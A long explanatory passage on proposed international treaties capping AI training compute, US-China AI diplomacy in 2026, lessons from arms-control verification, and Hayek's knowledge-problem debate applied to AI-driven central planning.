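Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP two years earlier, while working at the AI company Conjecture. A related policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), describes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Developers using more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. A single H100 can do that much computation in a month, so these rules would apply to much ordinary university research.

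Miotti's ban covers owning and using a model above the cap as well as training one. Such a ban was easier to imagine in 2023. Dozens of these models now exist, and many are free to download, so governments could not find every copy. MIRI's draft allows those models to stay in use and restricts only further training.

Miotti would have the thresholds reviewed at least once a year to account for better algorithms, instead of restricting research in general. Enforcement is the least developed part of his treaty. Governments would declare their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate later over independent inspections and an international agency. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. But the treaty does require governments to practise detecting and stopping a dangerous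 training run, which is useful work that a government could start without waiting for others.

Miotti also co-wrote *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI while its members ban everyone else from doing so. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this or how to enforce it.

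Under a much milder arrangement, governments would tell each other about serious AI incidents and share ways of testing models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about such incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

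| | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty | Incident channel and shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, supervised from 10<sup>22</sup> | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, regulated from 10<sup>21</sup> | No limit |
| Research | Restricted | No general limit, but a ban on developing human-level AI | No limit |
| Who checks | The technical body, plus the United States and China separately | Governments at first, an agency later | Each government checks its own companies |
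| Response to a breach | Sanctions, denial of chips, then disruption | Report to the Security Council | None, as there is no cap to breach |

An incident channel requires little of either side, so it is far easier to agree on. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not slow development, but Scher and colleagues also propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, then adding the more demanding parts as political support grows.

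### Why a state would join, comply or cheat

A government deciding whether to comply must consider what it could gain by cheating and what it would lose if its rival cheated. Suppose it scores an open race at 0 and mutual restraint at 10, because restraint makes the world safer. Building superintelligence in secret while its rival held back would score 15, and holding back while its rival built it in secret would score −20. If either side catches the other cheating in time, the agreement collapses and the race resumes, for a score of 0.

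| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Both comply | This country cheats | Its rival cheats | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 13.5 | −18 | Cheat, or stay out and race |
| 50% | 10 | 7.5 | −10 | Join and comply, if the rival probably will too |
| 90% | 10 | 1.5 | −2 | Join and comply, unless the rival is very likely to cheat |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on detection. If the chance of catching a cheat is below one in three, a country does better by cheating than by complying. A rival with the same scores will reach the same conclusion, so a country that complies can expect to lose badly. Better detection also protects a country that complies. With a 50 percent chance of detection, joining the treaty is better than racing only if the rival is more likely to comply than to cheat. At 90 percent, joining is better unless the chance that the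 rival will cheat is above about 83 percent.

The best choice also depends on what a government expects from superintelligence. If it believed a secret project would bring safe and lasting dominance, worth 50 instead of 15, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 percent to deter it. A government that thought the project would probably kill everyone would have no reason to cheat, even without monitoring. This is why Scher and colleagues expect political support to appear once leaders understand the danger.

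Neither government seems to hold such a firm view. In DigiChina's forum on the leaders' May summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor describes a Chinese fear that American companies will build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving its networks exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want common rules on misuse and crises, but Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it less likely to accept a freeze. The United States, for its part, would have to give up its lead.

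Suspicion could wreck an agreement even if both sides were complying. Scher and colleagues would not rely on voluntary declarations, because they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Violations must also be detected quickly. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s, allowed to run existing models under the agreement, could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours if its owner switched to training, and reach 10<sup>26</sup> in a month. Inspectors who visited once a quarter would find out too late. Scher and colleagues think destroying the chips might be safer, since a country would then need perhaps a decade to rebuild, but they want people to be able to keep using existing AI.

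### Enforcing the cap on a state that refuses

Under MIRI's draft, a country that discovers a forbidden training run on its own territory must halt and report it. Scher and colleagues propose diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans against a government that refuses to stop or never joined the treaty. Members would also refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them.

Denying chips should work well against a country with few of its own. China is a harder case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chips the United States would license to them, because they were trying to build their own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He thought they were probably many years behind. But a country denied new chips could still use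 the ones it had. About 32,000 H100s are enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and sanctions often take much longer than that to change a government's mind.

If these measures failed, members could disrupt the project themselves. The draft doesn't specify how, but the means could include a cyberattack, sabotage or a military strike. Members would promise to assist such action against outsiders, or at least not impede it. Gathering chips at declared sites also makes them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues hope the threat of disruption alone would deter most governments. They think members could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, even though many are close to cities.

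A nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war, or attack the other side's data centres in return. The draft adds to this risk by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but a dispute over a modest overrun could quickly look like a threat to humanity.

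False alarms add to the risks of enforcing a treaty by attacking suspected sites. Suppose banned training runs are hidden at 20 of 1,000 suspicious sites, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 percent of those sites but wrongly accuse 5 percent of the others. They would accuse 18 guilty sites and 49 innocent ones, so if every accused site were attacked, nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit the wrong target. Inspecting a site before attacking it would prevent most of these mistakes, but a government that was cheating would use the delay to finish its training run.

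A threat of sabotage is most believable against a weak country and least believable against the United States or China, which have most of the chips. If one of them broke the agreement, the other might resume its own AI development instead of risking war. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

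### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has proposed anything close to MIRI's draft. After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with the incident channel. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which the White House promises "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

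Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said the American aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and set up direct warnings of serious incidents. He did not list limits on training.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour on 19 November, but it isn't clear whether that was the promised exchange. Press accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel that day but expected to do so soon.

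The day after the meeting, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This was the meeting's clearest result, but it doesn't limit how large a model either country may train, and Bessent added that it would not change their competition for AI supremacy.

Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. But in a speech at the same summit, Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI.

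Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they listed the drawbacks of one, including the loss of valuable uses of AI, leaked secrets and losses in financial markets. A year later there is more talk about the danger, but McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can manage for now. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

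## What arms control shows about verification

A treaty that capped AI training would depend on inspections, which governments have argued over since the early Cold War. Four cases show what inspectors can count, how often they visit and what they miss.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit some of the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected the visits would be a cover for spying.

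The two sides haggled over how many visits to allow each year. In August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 and the Soviets three, according to Time magazine's chronology of the talks. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961 and later offered two or three again. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) replied that the United States had already reduced its request to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven.

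*Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), from the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows how officials justified their numbers at a White House meeting that month. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six inspections, or perhaps eight to ten, would make a significant secret test too risky. CIA head John McCone believed that with careful planning the Soviets could hold a useful series of tests in different places undetected.

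Suppose that five of the 60 events were secret tests and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Three visits would have a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 47 percent, and 20 visits 88 percent. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious events would do better, but the chance would still rise gradually, with no point at which the doubt disappeared. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) concludes that each government's number of visits was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.

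In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a compromise: Khrushchev could keep his three inspections for the whole country and allow two more in the Kurile Islands alone. About 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes happened in the islands, which had no important military bases. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country. But the governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

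### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of a little over two per site.

Nuclear inspectors work partly like warehouse auditors. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If inspectors find only 590 kg, someone may have stolen 10 kg, or the scales may have been slightly wrong. A 0.3 percent error in weighing the deliveries could explain the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) notes that under a ban on nuclear weapons, some discrepancy would be inevitable even in countries that complied faithfully.

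The checks also have to be quick. If a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect it within a month.

Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls these protocols indispensable for showing that a country has no undeclared material. But access can still be narrow. At North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, inspectors could visit only three of the many buildings, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

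Inspectors' knowledge can quickly go out of date when they lose access, as happened in Iran. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later it still had no access to the damaged sites, and the IAEA (2026) said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there. That material included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a joint statement published by the UK government (2026). The statement blamed Iran for preventing inspections, while the IAEA attributed the complete halt in inspections in February 2026 to the military conflict. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness, because inspectors who lost access for a year would have to find and count the chips again.

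### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. Governments collect declarations from chemical companies and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. For example, the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes one declaration made after each year ends and others, made before the next year begins, that cover planned work with the most closely controlled chemicals.

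Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the strict accounting used for nuclear material rarely suits chemistry, so the OPCW uses something closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Its inspectors look at buildings and equipment, interview staff, read records and take samples. According to Diplomat Magazine, they carry out 241 industry inspections a year. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years, though they visit riskier plants more often.

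A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block it only with a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The later treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not come into force, would make inspections harder to start, since 30 of its 51 council members would have to vote in favour.

But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risks, and a failed inspection might also have discredited the procedure. Governments had good reason to request one in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after a nerve-gas attack on a suburb of Damascus and under threat of American strikes. International teams eliminated its declared stockpile in about a year, but by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about whether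 Syria had declared everything.

Instead, the OPCW set up special missions with the Syrian government's consent. When a joint investigation with the UN began to blame Syrian forces, Russia vetoed its renewal. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks three years earlier. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the OPCW staff's first formal charge that a member had used chemical weapons. According to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the OPCW has since visited at least two more places that Syria may have been required to declare.

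Even willing members were slow to comply. Trapp reports that almost a third of first declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, more than two years after the convention took effect. The United States and Russia missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. The OPCW responded by setting new timetables and requiring regular reports, and avoided formal sanctions so that the two countries would keep cooperating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty allows 120 days for gathering chips, which looks very short compared with this record.

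### Counting missiles and warheads

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow limited a small number of large weapons, and each side inspected the other. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the first treaty, START, assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher instead of counting warheads directly. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads, much as counting chips gives an upper limit on computation. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors check the actual number.

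Each side could make 18 inspections a year, or 252 between them over seven years. They had made all 252 by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association. They had also exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about where their weapons were and when they moved, so inspectors could check what they found against a detailed declaration.

Under the treaty limiting intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could watch chips leaving a factory in the same way.

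Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States declared this a breach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. President Putin suspended Russia's participation soon afterwards, and both countries stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. They relied on satellites and other intelligence, and couldn't settle the question without inspectors.

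New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. There were no inspections in its last three years, yet the United States found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, which suggests that limits can hold for a while without inspections. But both countries had planned their forces around those limits, and each had years of data about the other. The United States and China have no such history of inspecting each other's AI data centres.

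### The Alva Myrdal Centre's data

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day meeting of about 60 people to look for lessons for AI in its database of arms-control agreements. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

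In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of these arrangements had the parties inspect each other. In treaties with more members, an international institution carried out the inspections 47 percent of the time. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals. Every clause that protected satellite spying from interference came from a two-country treaty.

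Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate for AI, organised like the OPCW. It would monitor power supplies, chip exports and cloud use continuously, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. That would avoid the reluctance seen over Syria, but false alarms could create a lot of work. One every two days would mean about 180 unnecessary inspections a year, three-quarters as many as the OPCW carries out across the whole chemical industry.

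In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues asked whether governments write stronger verification into treaties on more dangerous weapons. They scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends on how many checks an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, how independent they are, whether inspections start automatically, whether the text protects satellite monitoring and how much of a weapon's life cycle the agreement covers. The researchers chose the weights themselves, with the number of checks and inspectors' access counting most.

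| Agreement | Score | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | American and Soviet strategic weapons |
| New START | 56.84 | American and Russian strategic weapons |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Intermediate-range missiles |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Iran's nuclear programme |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | Observation flights over members' territory |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Biological weapons |
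| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than the others, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, although biological weapons can be extremely dangerous. The Open Skies Treaty covers no weapon, but it scored above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains these cases better than the danger does. Most of the highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which had similar power and similar reasons to demand access.

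These scores measure what a treaty allows, which may differ greatly from what happens. New START came second although there were no inspections in its final years, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Both studies were also short and covered few treaties, so their percentages are more useful as descriptions of past practice than as predictions about AI.

### Comparing AI with weapons

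AI computing has something in common with each kind of weapon:

| | Missiles | Nuclear material | Chemicals | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What satellites can see | Silos and bases | Large plants | Plants | Large data centres and their power supply |
| Lawful civilian uses | Few | Electricity, medicine, research | Thousands of products | Almost anything people do with computers |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | The recipe, but not the chemical | The trained model and the code, but not the chips |
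| Who holds the secrets | Armed forces | Governments and companies | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| How fast it changes | Over decades | Over decades | Slowly | Within months |

Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is big and stays in one place, like a silo, but it can switch between permitted and forbidden work, like a fermenter that could make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

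### Why AI might be easier to verify

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each has a serial number and can be counted. Uranium has to be weighed, so a shortfall of 0.3 percent may only be a measurement error. If a register lists 10,000 chips at a site and inspectors find 9,990, they know that ten are missing.

Frontier AI also has fewer important sites than the chemical industry. About 140 data centres were above 100 megawatts in 2023. Even if that number has doubled, 241 inspections a year would be nearly enough to visit each one. Large training runs take weeks and leave evidence before the model is finished.

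The most encouraging difference may be that each check could be less intrusive. In 1963 every inspection required letting foreigners into Soviet territory, so the two sides fought over single visits. Once a data centre has trustworthy recording devices, inspectors could sample thousands of records remotely, and the devices could hide most of what the computers were doing. Daley calls for systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what it has revealed. But he says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

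The Chemical Weapons Convention also partly addresses the problem of changing technology. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those not yet invented. Its routine inspections, however, follow a fixed list. An AI treaty could similarly ban a dangerous purpose or capability in general terms and use a compute threshold only to choose which sites to inspect.

### Why AI might be harder to verify

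Sceptics argue first that inspectors would find it harder to identify a violation with AI than with chemical weapons. Finding a tank of sarin at a factory is damning because the nerve gas has no civilian use, but finding 50,000 chips proves very little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, and an inspector would have to judge which capabilities were dangerous.

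Inspectors can confirm that a missile will never fly by watching workers cut it up, but watching a company delete a model can't assure them that nobody kept a copy. A ban on training can still work if inspectors catch the run before it finishes. The IAEA's goal of detection within a month would be far too slow for this, because a large site could exceed a low cap within hours.

Inspectors may need to see what the other side most wants to hide. Network traffic and chip use could reveal how a leading laboratory trains its models, or how quickly a country could redirect computing to its armed forces. Wiesner could offer extra inspections in the Kurile Islands because the false alarms there came from places with few military secrets, whereas ordinary and secret AI work may take place in the same building.

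Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis software can speed up this cycle, because the same software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier.

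An AI inspectorate would struggle to hire and keep people who understood the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years. Its inspection rules have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors might need new rules every 6 to 24 months.

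Much of this disagreement depends on what a treaty would limit. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of checking declared work at a few hundred large data centres, which is similar to counting missiles and auditing chemical plants. A low cap would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites far smaller than Iraq's.

Daley therefore proposes starting with an agreement that only requires advance notice of large training runs and lets monitored runs go ahead. Even this agreement would appeal mainly to countries that doubted they could win a lasting lead. He suggests that American and Chinese scientists begin testing equipment together before their governments fix their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed much of the monitoring system that the later test ban adopted, but it took two decades.

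## The argument that central authorities cannot gather dispersed knowledge

To limit frontier AI, an authority has to learn things that other people know, such as where chips are or how risky a model is. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Another economist, Daron Acemoglu (2023), notes that people have used this argument for decades to reject all kinds of regulation, although Hayek's target was narrower.

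### Hayek's premises and the price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make the best use of its resources when nobody knows all the relevant facts. His argument has five premises:

1. Using resources well takes knowledge of particular circumstances. Somebody has to know that a machine is idle, that a warehouse has surplus stock or that a ship is about to sail half empty.
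2. This knowledge is spread among many people. Each has a small part of it, and the parts may contradict one another.
3. It changes quickly. A factory manager has to make new arrangements every day because of things nobody knew the day before.
4. Much of it can't be passed to a central authority. Statistics lump together goods that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine how best to use them.
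5. Prices tell people what they need to know for their own decisions, without anyone collecting the rest.

Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions, and that prices should coordinate those decisions. He argued that a central authority directing the whole economy would use less of what people know.

In 1945 Hayek claimed only that this kind of knowledge can't be put into statistics. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he went further and argued that people could not describe many of their most useful skills in detail or report them to a government agency.

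Hayek used tin to explain how prices work. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin cut back, and some switch to other materials. The prices of those materials then rise too, so their users also adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know why it became scarcer.

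Suppose that doing without a kilogram of tin would cost a can maker $35 and a solder maker $60. At $30 a kilogram, both buy tin. If the price rises to $40, the can maker switches to another metal and the solder maker keeps buying. A planner who instead cut both firms' supplies equally would waste $25 on every kilogram taken from the solder maker rather than the can maker. To avoid this waste, the planner would need to know this cost for every user of tin and would need new figures whenever conditions changed.

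Hayek expected prices to lead people to adjust in roughly the right direction, though not perfectly, and less well where prices were slow to change.

### The dispute over socialist calculation

Hayek joined an older argument about whether a socialist government could plan an economy rationally. According to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the argument began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath claimed that the war had shown central planning to be feasible and that money might even become unnecessary.

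Ludwig von Mises disagreed in 1920, arguing that if the state owns all the mines, machines and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner who could make pipes from either copper or steel would then have no common unit for comparing the costs of the two methods.

The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners who knew people's preferences and the available resources could work out prices themselves (Davidson, 2024, *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*). Hayek answered that this assumed the problem away, because nobody gives planners that information.

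In an essay published in 1967, Lange later argued that computers had settled the matter. He wrote that a machine could solve the planner's equations "in less than a second" and that the market was a kind of computer from before the electronic age. The economists Boettke and Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), reply that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for a problem of computing.

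### Three readings of the argument

People who argue about Hayek and computers often mean different things by the knowledge problem:

| Reading | What the planner lacks | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The processing power to turn the data into a plan | Faster computers |
| Data | Facts that other people have but can't pass on in time or in a usable form | Sensors, records and software that capture local knowledge |
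| Discovery | Facts that nobody has yet, because they emerge only when people trade and compete | Perhaps only trade and competition |

Most of Hayek's essay supports the reading that central authorities lack the necessary data. The reading that they lack the computing power to process it fits poorly, because Hayek grants at the outset that if one mind had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic".

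The discovery reading comes mainly from Hayek's 1968 lecture. He points out that a sporting contest would be absurd if everyone knew in advance who would win. Similarly, he thinks competition between firms is useful because it reveals facts that would otherwise stay unknown, including which goods are worth making.

Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people could not say offhand what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out when they have to choose between a $1.99 can and a free drinking fountain at an airport, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. A planner could not get this number by surveying them beforehand, because it would not exist yet.

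### Could AI do the planner's job?

Acemoglu had asked on Twitter whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had vastly more computing power, according to Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023). That question challenges only the computing reading. In his essay the following month, Acemoglu called the hope that AI could run a socialist economy "only a superficial critique of Hayek". He defended the data reading, arguing that even a very powerful language model could not deal with knowledge that never enters statistics, and the discovery reading, arguing that markets create information as well as use it.

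Acemoglu's other objection to AI planning was about power. Stalin knew what he was doing when he took grain from Ukraine in the early 1930s, and better data would not have saved the five million people who died in the famine.

He was more worried that AI would centralise information within the market economy. A few large companies were leading its development, and much of humanity might come to rely on the same model for information. If so, markets might no longer make good use of dispersed knowledge. He therefore suggested that governments might need to regulate AI to preserve the decentralisation Hayek wanted.

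Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) challenge Hayek more directly in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They use a model of property rights to work out when central control is more efficient. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Contracts can't specify everything a manager should do, so her effort to learn local tastes depends on what she expects to gain from it. If she owns her café, she can still earn something from that effort after falling out with headquarters. She can't if headquarters owns it, so she has less reason to try. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, which makes each manager's effort more valuable.

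In the model, coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Without headquarters, she could still get a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the effort's value before that multiplication. Earnings are split according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join.

Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, central ownership gives the manager an incentive of λ/6 and local ownership gives her 1/6 + α/2. Headquarters' own incentive is at least as strong when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is sure to be better if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives:

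λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own (α = 0.2), central ownership would certainly be better once coordination raised the value of her effort by more than 60 percent. It might be better even with a smaller gain if headquarters' own effort mattered enough.

AI affects the model in two ways. First, it can turn local knowledge into something headquarters can own. As long as only the manager knows what her neighbourhood likes, headquarters gains nothing by owning her ovens, because it can't use them well without her. The model therefore favours local ownership, as Hayek would expect. If software can learn the same things from sales records, the knowledge can move to headquarters and the condition above applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's detailed sales data can already give it the advantage over a local shopkeeper.

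The other channel is processing capacity. Suppose the chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can handle information from only *K* of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to be better when:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that could handle ten of them would need coordination to make effort about twelve times as valuable. If AI let it handle all 100, coordination would only need to make effort just over 20 percent more valuable.

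The first channel challenges the data reading, and greater processing capacity challenges the computing reading. The model leaves the discovery reading largely untouched, because it includes no rival chains and assumes that the manager's local knowledge already exists.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence of all three, but much of it is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. These cases show that information technology can help a company centralise, but the decline of small shops may also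 have had other causes.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe limits to centralisation. AI systems do badly on rare cases with little data, and the law may require a human to make some decisions. Distance is another limit. A Mars rover has to act on its own because a signal can take about 20 minutes to reach it. They expect such exceptions to cover less and less of the economy, but they assume an AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

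### Knowledge that may stay out of reach

Davidson concedes the computing reading, writing that AI would be hugely useful if planning were only a matter of logic. He defends the data reading by pointing to tacit knowledge, the skills and judgments that people can't fully explain. Somebody has to make this knowledge explicit before an AI can use it, and that is costly.

Davidson's example is General Motors, which in the 1920s collected local information so that its head office could plan. A downturn in 1924 revealed that the company had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. Davidson takes this as evidence that a firm can't plan without information from the outside market. But General Motors responded by making dealers report their sales and by buying data on new car registrations, so the example also suggests that a central office can obtain some of the knowledge it lacks.

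Davidson has a better argument against extending Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's results to a whole economy. He takes it from the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that large companies can plan internally only because they can refer to prices outside the company. A carmaker that builds its own engines can check what other firms charge for engines. A single owner of the entire economy would have no outside prices to check. Walmart's success therefore doesn't show that a state could plan everything.

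Davidson argues that AI learns from past data, while entrepreneurs discover opportunities that nobody has seen before. He supports this with a 2023 study of the limits of language models. The objection is weaker now than when he wrote, because AI systems also run experiments and take in live data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite protein structure predictions as knowledge that AI itself has produced.

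The discovery reading would still apply if AI were creative, though. To learn what people would pay for a new product, a planner's AI would probably have to offer it at several prices and see who bought it. To find out whether someone else could make the product more cheaply, the AI would have to let them try, and the planner would then be running something close to a market.

In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because the necessary data were missing. He thinks the old debate about socialism and the new one about AI are the same in important respects.

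*Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture by Sunstein published on the Blog of the APA, describes an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds. They let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Half the visitors chose without seeing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups, whose members could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on its early downloads, although the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

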